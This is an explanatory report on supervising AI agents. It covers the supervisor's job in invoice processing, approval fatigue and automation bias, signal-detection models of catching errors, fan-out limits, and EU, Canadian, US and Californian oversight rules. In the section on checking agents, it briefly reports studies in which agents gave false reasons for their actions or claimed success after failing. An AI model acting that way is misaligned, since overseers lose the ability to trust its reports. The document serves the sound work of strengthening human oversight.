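# Training and certifying the staff who supervise AI agents

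## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human direction in between. For example, an agent told to process the week's invoices opens the mailbox, reads the attachments, looks up the suppliers and writes entries into the accounts. Organisations that give agents this kind of work usually keep an employee answerable for it. This supervisor, as distinct from a line manager of people, is assigned to watch, approve, correct or stop the agent's work. Human oversight is the wider arrangement by which people monitor an AI system and can intervene, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk.

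Employers who want competent supervisors turn to courses and certificates, but three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether supervisors catch an agent's errors, whether training helps them catch more, and whether a certificate shows that its holder can catch them. People may learn a good deal about AI from a course and still miss the same errors as before, and some certificates show only that a person attended. The answers to all three questions depend on what the job consists of.

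### One job from start to finish

Accounts payable, the office that pays a company's suppliers, is a convenient example because agents already work there and mistakes cost money. Its central check is the three-way match. A clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and with the goods receipt, which records what arrived. If the price or quantity differs, the clerk holds the payment.

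Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product that watches a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, identifies the supplier and drafts an entry for the accounts. An employee with the title "agent supervisor" helps with unclear cases and reviews the drafts. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent never posts an invoice without a person's approval. Other designs also make payments. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, finding duplicates and executing payments. Suppose a clerk supervises an agent that processes invoices and pays them.

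The clerk's work starts before the agent runs. Someone has to settle which records the agent may change, how much it may pay and which actions need permission. In Microsoft's product an administrator assigns the permissions, so the clerk may inherit limits that somebody else chose. New suppliers deserve particular care, since a fraudster can invent one. When Microsoft's agent creates a supplier record, the software blocks that record until a person lifts the block, and Microsoft notes that companies usually telephone the supplier's finance department first. Programmers who use coding agents put a lot of effort into this stage too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, some of whom wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, drafted a plan together with the agent, and cut large tasks into pieces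 small enough to check. (Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, so some of these habits may belong to one company.)

A running agent pauses at certain points and displays an approval prompt, a request for permission to act. The clerk might have to accept a supplier match or release a payment. Doing this properly means opening the invoice and comparing it with the records. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* describes coloured icons that help direct the clerk's attention, with orange marking values in which the agent has low confidence and white marking those that are probably right. Some values marked white will still be wrong. When the clerk presses "Done", the system records their name and the date, even if they haven't read anything.

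Between prompts, the clerk can follow the agent's progress in a list of completed steps and look for signs of trouble, such as a run that takes far longer than usual or an invoice number that appears twice. The clerk then checks the result, for which the agent's own closing report is weak evidence. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes a three-way match in which the first posting returns only the word "submitted", and only the ledger shows whether the posting went through.

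In Microsoft's software, a clerk can stop the agent with a click and a confirmation, but Microsoft warns that a stopped task can't be restarted and that the document may remain incomplete, in which case the clerk has to finish it by hand. Stopping a payment run halfway is worse, because running it again may pay some suppliers twice unless the clerk first finds out which payments went out. Fixing a double payment means recovering the money from the bank or the supplier, correcting the ledger, and telling whoever maintains the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats such reports to the maintainer as a link between two layers of oversight, the people who correct single outputs as they appear and the people who study many cases and change the system.

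### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A supervisor can act before, during or after the agent's action, and the choice changes what the job demands.

A supervisor who approves each action can prevent any harm they recognise, but they must make a decision every time. Microsoft caps its agent at 500 invoices a day, and a clerk who spent one minute on each draft would need more than eight hours to review that many. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop paying close attention to them.

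A person monitoring an agent has no decisions to make unless something looks wrong, but must pay steady attention. Monitoring also works only if errors become visible while there is still time to act. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly, which would not be true of an agent that runs all night. Intervening partway through a task also worked badly. One developer found that new instructions did not bring a straying agent back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

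Reviewing work afterwards lets the supervisor see the whole batch and choose where to look. It suits drafts, which anyone can still change, much better than payments. It also does not remove the problem of volume. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

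In practice a company will mix the modes, for example by requiring approval for new suppliers and large sums and checking a sample of the rest. It can be hard to tell from the manual which mode applies. According to Microsoft's FAQ, a human must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, but according to Microsoft's overview, whether a supervisor reviews the draft depends on the settings and the agent's confidence. A clerk has to find out which applies in their own office.

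### Why an agent is harder to check than a score

Much of the earlier thinking about oversight concerned systems that give one output, such as a credit score, which a reviewer can check against the applicant's file. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's supervisor must also judge its intermediate actions, which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

The final result may not show a supervisor where an agent went wrong, or that it went wrong at all. In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) describe an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines. If the ledger comes out wrong, the agent may have fetched the wrong supplier's terms, miscalculated an adjustment, or dropped one invoice and shifted every later entry onto the wrong record. They tested language models on long, repetitive exercises of this sort. The best model's average accuracy per item fell from 91%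 on the shortest documents to 55% on the longest, and it completed only 41 of the 240 longest documents without an error. The outputs kept their format better than their content. For example, a model would produce a properly sorted list of the wrong items. These were open-weight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest agents on sale. The gap between format and content matters more to a supervisor, because work that has gone wrong in this way still looks tidy.

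A silent defect is an error in an agent's work that triggers no warning and passes the automatic checks. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes an invoice reconciliation trial with nine invoices, in which an automatic reviewer caught three extraction errors. If the reviewer had missed them, they would have produced correctly laid-out tables with key values missing, and the later steps would have processed those tables without raising an error.

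A clerk who sees an agent handle a difficult reconciliation correctly once also has only weak evidence that it will do so again. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks, eight times each. The best model met 56% of the graders' criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts, although one model succeeded at least once on 21.5% of them.

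Unlike a system that gives only a score, an agent leaves a record of its work. Microsoft's product keeps a timeline of every step, and a supervisor who suspects a problem can work back through it if there is time. Such a record is useful if it shows what the agent did. An agent's own explanation of its actions is less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their behaviour, or reported success after a failure. The way a job is set up can also give a human checker somewhere to start. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering every item, saving work at checkpoints and splitting long jobs.

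### The limits of the person watching

Three terms from the study of automation describe what goes wrong with human supervisors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, a clerk might confirm a supplier match even though the invoice in front of them shows a different bank account. Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive when little is happening, and it declines over time. Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A clerk who returns from lunch to an approval prompt in the middle of a payment run has very little of it.

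The classic account of how automation produces these problems is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers who try to remove the unreliable human operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Vigilance experiments suggest that nobody can attend effectively to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Operators also cannot follow the machine's decisions in real time, because it was installed to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Their skills fade without use, yet they have to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and running it takes more skill than usual. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems,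 which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

A clerk who approves drafts avoids much of the time pressure that worried Bainbridge, because an invoice can usually wait until morning, while a reactor can get out of control in seconds. A clerk who watches live payments still faces that pressure. Fading skill and wandering attention are problems for both.

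### Six abilities

Supervising an AI agent takes several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between noticing a cue, interpreting it correctly, and being able to intervene. For training and testing, it also helps to pair each ability with something an observer could see.

| Ability | What an observer would see the clerk do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the work itself | With the agent switched off, compares invoices, orders and receipts, lists every discrepancy and says which invoices the company should pay |
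| Knowledge of this system's typical failures | Before opening a batch, names the fields and kinds of invoice on which this agent goes wrong, and checks those first |
| Noticing errors | Picks out a wrong entry that carries no warning, and leaves the correct entries alone |
| Deciding whether to intervene | Lets the item through, corrects it, stops the run or refers it to a colleague, and gives a reason that fits the sum at stake |
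| Intervening correctly | Stops the right task, lists the payments that went out, and repairs the records without adding a second error |
| Judging one's own attention | Takes a break or hands over after realising that they have approved several invoices without opening them |

Long experience in accounts gives a clerk the first ability and only part of the second. Benchek and colleagues analysed failed attempts by the three best models and found that reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of the failures, so an agent may find every document it needs and still draw the wrong conclusion. Products also have gaps that a newcomer would not guess. For example, Microsoft's agent does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies. If the clerk assumes that the software has done the three-way match, the match will not be done. Knowledge of these gaps applies to one version of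 one product, and an update can make it out of date.

Measuring how well a supervisor notices errors requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of the agent's real errors that the supervisor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct actions that the supervisor wrongly stops or changes. A clerk who rejected every invoice would have a perfect hit rate but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, and suppliers with valid invoices would go unpaid.

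Judging one's own attention is the ability employers are most likely to leave out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching supervisors to recognise when they have stopped scrutinising, but theirs is a position paper and includes no trial of such teaching. Another difficulty is that tired supervisors have to notice their tiredness with the attention they have left.

### What training cannot supply

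A clerk could have all six abilities and still be unable to prevent a bad payment. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold, and the employer and the software's designer control much of what is needed to meet them.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor lacks it if the stop button does not work or the company routinely ignores their objections. The second condition, epistemic access, means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary, but a clerk who sees the agent's summary and cannot open the goods receipt does not know enough. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Drink or lack of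 sleep can destroy it, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. A bonus for the number of invoices cleared discourages this, and so can a duty to justify each rejection in writing, if it teaches people that approval is less trouble.

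On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. This is not meant as a legal definition. If the account is right, an employer cannot make a clerk morally responsible for an agent's payments simply by naming them supervisor. People seem to feel the difference between being given the role and meeting the conditions. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

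Sterz and colleagues think that training can in principle help with all four conditions, for instance by teaching people to notice sooner that their attention is slipping, or to carry out a manoeuvre that gives them more control. Practice does make a clerk quicker with the existing controls, but it cannot add missing ones or give the clerk access to records that the software hides.

The same account covers time and authority, which an employer can withhold without noticing. A supervisor who has only a few seconds to answer a warning may not have time to understand it or, in the extreme, even to press the button. Gaube and colleagues list authority separately from skill. A skilled clerk may recognise a false invoice and know how to halt the run, but lack permission to do so while the manager is out. The employer can settle both matters before the agent starts by deciding which payments the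 clerk may stop without asking and how many drafts an hour one person can reasonably check.

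## What laws and official rules require

The law may not require an employer to let a clerk stop a payment run without asking, or to give them time to read the invoices. That depends on the country and, in Europe, on the agent's purpose. The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A company that buys an invoice agent is a deployer. Every deployer must support its staff in learning about AI. Only deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must appoint trained and competent overseers, and that duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

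### AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers and deployers of every AI system, whatever its risk. Its original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required these organisations to do their best to give employees, and anyone else who operated the systems on their behalf, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". AI literacy here means the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harms, but the Act did not define a sufficient level.

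The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the article on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what their people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A new sentence makes clear that organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. If the accounts clerk takes a suitable course and still cannot recognise a false invoice, that failure alone does not put the employer in breach.

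The duty is weaker but enforceable. According to the Commission's updated answers to common questions, quoted in *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), national authorities began enforcing Article 4 on 2 August 2026 and can impose penalties. Enforcement becomes more likely when someone can trace an incident to a lack of training. The Commission states that organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of their training. The National Law Review reported that the Commission's earlier guidance also told employers they should document their measures but did not need external certification. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, warns that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough, and suggests additional measures for high-risk systems.

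### Overseeing a high-risk system

For high-risk systems the Act goes further and divides the work between provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
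- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system by a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last item would be hard to meet for many agents. For example, a stop button that leaves a payment run half finished, with no list of the suppliers already paid, hardly brings the system to a safe state.

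The item on automation bias is much easier to satisfy formally, because it covers only awareness of the bias, not success in resisting it. A clerk who can define automation bias may still approve a false invoice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find the awareness requirement hard to enforce. Workload is part of that context, and although the provider can put a warning on the screen, the employer decides how many decisions the clerk faces in an hour.

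The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers that deploy AI systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It lists competence and training separately, so a record of attending training seems insufficient by itself. Authority is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which a clerk lacks if they must ask an absent manager before stopping the system. The article does not define support, but it could sensibly be read to include enough time and access to the underlying records.

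Article 26 sets no syllabus, minimum hours, examination or renewal period, and it leaves employers free to organise their own staff. However, they must follow the provider's instructions for use, which can include oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider's manual may therefore influence the content of training more than the Act does. Some other duties imply that someone on the staff must be able to recognise a risk or serious incident and know whom to contact. A deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities if it has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

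The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities are exempt where this rule is disproportionate under other law.

Employers still lack official guidance on how much competence is "necessary". The amending regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline for them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, but technical standards under the Act mainly help providers show that their products comply.

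### The postponed dates

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its lawmakers blamed delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up national authorities.

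Some employers will have longer to comply, because the rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that starts using a recruitment agent in mid-2027 might therefore have no Article 26 duties towards its overseers until the provider redesigns the product. Agents change often, and the regulation does not settle whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether public authorities also benefit from the postponed starting dates (*EU AI Act News*, 2026).

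### When an office agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give the most detailed account of which AI systems count as high-risk. Apart from safety components in products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

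Matching and paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so an agent that does this work is ordinarily not high-risk, however large the payments. The employer must give the clerk who supervises it only the support that Article 4 requires. For a colleague in personnel who supervises an agent that ranks job applicants, the employer will have to meet the fuller requirements of Article 26, even if the company fills only three posts a year. The rules differ because the law aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and largely leaves companies to protect their own money.

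Small changes in an agent's task can determine whether it counts as high-risk. An agent that scores the credit of private individuals is high-risk, but one that judges companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not. An agent can draft a job advertisement from qualifications that a person has chosen without being high-risk, but according to Mayer Brown, one that generates the required qualifications is high-risk. The high-risk rules don't apply to an agent that assigns work by employees' availability or to those who hold a forklift permit, but they do apply if it assigns work by how quickly employees answer emails.

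Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk, because the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. The four exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has finished, checks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparatory tasks. Converting scanned documents into text or finding duplicates can qualify, and invoice agents do both. A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exemptions.

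The exemptions will be hard to apply to AI agents, because the draft assesses linked components as a whole. Suppose a recruitment agent converts CVs into text, compares them with the job description and recommends five candidates. Converting the CVs would be harmless on its own, but here it is part of a system that materially influences decisions about people. Having a manager choose among the five doesn't make the agent exempt, because recommending specific candidates is more than preparatory work.

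Many offices buy general-purpose agents. To decide what such an agent is for, the European Commission looks at the provider's instructions, contracts and sales material together. If these present the agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertisements show the agent sorting job applications. If the provider does exclude them but an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the employer may have changed the agent's intended purpose and taken on the provider's legal duties, including those on design in Article 14.

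The same rules can apply to employers who use AI to train their supervisors. If an AI system scores an employee's training and the score affects appraisals, promotion or continued employment, the draft classifies the system as high-risk. That category excludes a tool that gives feedback only to the employee in a voluntary course. A company that let an AI system decide which clerks passed a compulsory supervision test would probably need a trained person to oversee that system.

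These details could still change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### Canada, the United States and California

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019, with later amendments) is more specific about training. It binds federal departments, which use a questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. At level I, where effects on people are slight and brief, the directive requires no training. At level II, the department must provide documentation on the system's design and functions. At level III, staff must also complete training courses. At level IV, where effects are very serious and irreversible, the department must repeat the courses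 and have a way to verify that staff completed them. At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must give operators enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be periodic, at intervals the agency chooses, and specific to the product. An agency could meet the assessment requirement with anything from a practical test to a manager's opinion.

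California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, adopted in 2025, reach private businesses. They give people rights to notice and, in many cases, to opt out when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgement in matters such as hiring, pay, lending or housing. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved, which requires that the person:

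- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses it, along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

Under this definition, a manager who approves an agent's list of rejected applicants without opening it is not involved. California does not separately require businesses to train that manager, but a business that relies on the manager's involvement needs someone who can do the job. Businesses also have an incentive to use competent reviewers, because a competent reviewer can take a tool outside the California rules. The EU's draft guidelines offer no such incentive, since having a competent reviewer does not take a system off the EU's high-risk list.

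| Rule | Who needs training | In what | Proof | Renewal or examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4, in force | Staff and others who operate AI for the organisation | AI literacy suited to the people and the use | Internal record is enough | Neither |
| EU Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Overseers of high-risk systems | The system's limits, automation bias, interpreting output, intervening | No set form | Neither |
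| Canada's directive | Federal staff working with systems at levels III and IV | The system's design, function and use | Means of verifying completion at level IV | Recurring courses at level IV; no examination |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of federal high-impact AI | Interpreting output and managing risks | No set form | Periodic training; assessment of no set kind |
| California's regulations | No express training duty | Reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | No set form | Neither |

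None of these rules requires a supervisor to hold a certificate or creates a licence like the one pilots hold. An employer may still find a certificate useful as evidence of effort, but sellers are wrong to describe one as a legal requirement under these rules.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. If he is right, the requirement makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency that bought the system and the company that sold it avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, because they can blame the employee who was supposed to notice.

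Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives overseers some protection from being unfairly blamed. An employer that assigns oversight to an untrained clerk, or to one with no power to stop the system, has broken its own duty, and the clerk can cite that breach if the employer blames them. The EU also does not let a human reviewer lower a system's risk class. This removes one way of using people to legitimise a bad product, because the provider must still meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. California's rules offer less protection, though their definition of human involvement excludes a reviewer who only signs off on decisions.

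The reply fails when the task is beyond even a competent person with full authority. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Few people would want a public vote on a company's invoice agent, but a private employer could still require the same evidence. Article 26, as worded, does not require it, so an employer could appoint trained supervisors with every necessary power and never measure how many errors they catch.

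## What theory predicts about a supervisor's limits

To measure how many errors a supervisor catches, an employer has to separate skill from caution. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from a background that resembles it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. With a few assumptions, the theory predicts how well a supervisor of a given ability can perform.

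### Skill and suspicion

Suppose every action by the invoice agent leaves the clerk with some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors usually look worse than correct actions, but the two overlap, because some false invoices look ordinary and some genuine ones look odd. The clerk stops any action that looks worse than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the clerk's impressions separate errors from correct actions. The criterion, c, describes where the clerk puts the cut-off. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formulas:

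d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A clerk who catches 80% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of correct actions has a d′ of 2.49 and a c of 0.40. With a d′ of zero, the clerk would stop correct actions as often as wrong ones. A positive c means the clerk is reluctant to raise the alarm, and a negative c means they raise it readily.

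Suppose the clerk takes a course and the hit rate rises from 80% to 90%. The clerk may have become better at telling errors from correct work. If the false-alarm rate is still 5%, d′ has risen to 2.93. But a frightening talk about fraud could produce the same hit rate by moving the cut-off, which would leave d′ at 2.49 and raise the false-alarm rate to 11.4%. An employer who counts only the errors caught cannot tell these two outcomes apart.

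### When review does more harm than good

Suppose the clerk, before taking the course, reviews 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong. They catch 8 errors and miss 2. They also stop 5% of the 990 correct actions, or about 50, so only 8 of their about 58 alarms are real, or about one in seven. Although the clerk lets 95% of correct actions through, false alarms outnumber real ones because there are 99 times as many correct actions as errors.

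The clerk may catch an error but fail to fix it, or may stop a correct action and introduce an error, for instance by changing a valid amount. Suppose the clerk fixes 90% of the errors they catch and spoils a fifth of the correct actions they stop. Review then fixes about 7 errors and adds about 10, so the company ends up with nearly 13 errors instead of 10.

| Clerk | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Errors repaired | Correct actions spoiled |
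|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| More suspicious | 90% | 11.4% | 2.49 | 8.1 | 22.6 |
| More sensitive, catches more | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| More sensitive, stops less | 80% | 1.9% | 2.93 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

The suspicious clerk catches one more error than before but also spoils about 13 more correct actions. Even the clerk who has gained real skill does slightly more harm than good if they use it to catch more errors. In this example, the skilled clerk does better by using the extra skill to leave correct work alone.

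Review looks better when errors are more common or more expensive. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, it pays when

p × H × r × L > (1 − p) × FA × s × S + k

where r is the share of caught errors that the clerk repairs, L the cost of an error, s the share of wrongly stopped actions that the clerk spoils, S the cost of a spoiled action and k the cost of reviewing one action. With the original clerk, equal costs and free labour, the break-even point is about 14 errors in 1,000 actions.

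| Share of actions that are wrong | Repaired per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Break-even cost of an error, relative to a spoiled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 10.0 | 13.9 times |
| 1% | 7.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 times |
| 2% | 14.4 | 9.8 | 0.7 times |
| 5% | 36.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 times |

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, an undetected error costs €200 and a spoiled action costs €40. Reviewing 1,000 actions then saves about €1,040 before labour costs. At one minute per action, the review takes nearly 17 hours, so it is worthwhile only if the clerk's time costs less than about €63 an hour.

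The costs also determine how suspicious the clerk should be. In the rule that Peh and colleagues give, the best cut-off is

β* = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)

where V_CR and V_H are the values of passing a correct action and catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The clerk should stop an action only if its appearance is at least β* times as likely for an error as for a correct action. With 10 errors in 1,000, equal costs and the repair and damage rates above, β* is 22. A clerk with a d′ of 2.49 who followed this rule would catch only half the errors but stop only about 6 correct actions, repairing 4.5 and spoiling 1.3. If an error costs twenty times as much as a spoiled action, β* falls to 1.1, and the same clerk should stop one correct action in ten in order to catch 89% of the errors. A clerk who does not know what the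 errors cost cannot choose the right cut-off, however skilled they are.

### Rare errors

These calculations assume that the clerk's sensitivity stays constant as errors become rarer and the hours pass. Research on attention gives reasons to doubt this assumption.

Vigilance research began with people watching for brief signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the finding that vigilance declines over time to Mackworth's laboratory studies of 1948 and later. Since the early 1960s, researchers have asked whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity, become more reluctant to report a signal, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is a change in criterion, meaning how readily people report a signal, driven by motivation and effort. An employer might be able to correct a changed criterion with better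 incentives, but staff who have lost sensitivity probably need a break.

A clerk who watches a live payment run is in much the same position as Mackworth's subjects. Reviewing a batch of finished drafts is different, because each invoice stays on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who study images that stay in view and find three or four cancers in every 1,000 women screened. People miss rare targets in this kind of search too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and security officers also show this prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or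 more of targets when at most one item in ten contains one.

Part of the effect may be sensible, because β* rises when errors become rarer, and a person who wants to avoid pointless alarms should then demand stronger evidence. This does harm when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with cancer or a large fraudulent payment. A stricter criterion may not explain the whole effect, though. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, rare targets led to more misses and slower responses, but false alarms did not fall as they should have under a stricter criterion. Each session had only a few false alarms, however, so a reduction would have been hard to see.

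Either way, an improvement in the agent can make its supervisor worse at catching errors. If an update cuts the agent's error rate from 5% to 0.5%, the clerk will probably miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

This is hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the ordinary trials, and it also increased false alarms. An employer could copy this method by planting known errors in the clerk's work, but would have to count the extra false alarms as well as the extra catches.

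### How many agents one person can supervise

So far the clerk has had one agent and enough time for it. Researchers in robotics have a simple model of how many machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as

fan-out = (IE + NT) ÷ IE

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to get it working again. If an invoice agent runs for 20 minutes between problems and a clerk needs 4 minutes to fix each one, fan-out is (20 + 4) ÷ 4, or six agents per clerk. By the time the clerk has helped the other five, the first needs help again.

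Six agents is the upper limit, because supervising six would keep the clerk busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the clerk busy 67% of the time and five would take 83%, so four is a more realistic number.

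The effort each agent requires also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide this effort into choosing which robot to help, working out its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They suspect that working out the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. For the clerk, working out the situation means remembering which supplier the third agent was dealing with and what that agent had already tried.

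Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea by having students race to search a maze with simulated robots. Participants kept an average of 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way round. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. A fan-out measured on easy invoices is therefore a poor guide to the fan-out on difficult ones. The researchers first estimated neglect time by letting the robots run alone, but this gave times that were too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot.

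The basic formula assumes that the person notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell add the time a machine spends waiting, WT, to the time the person spends on it, IT:

fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

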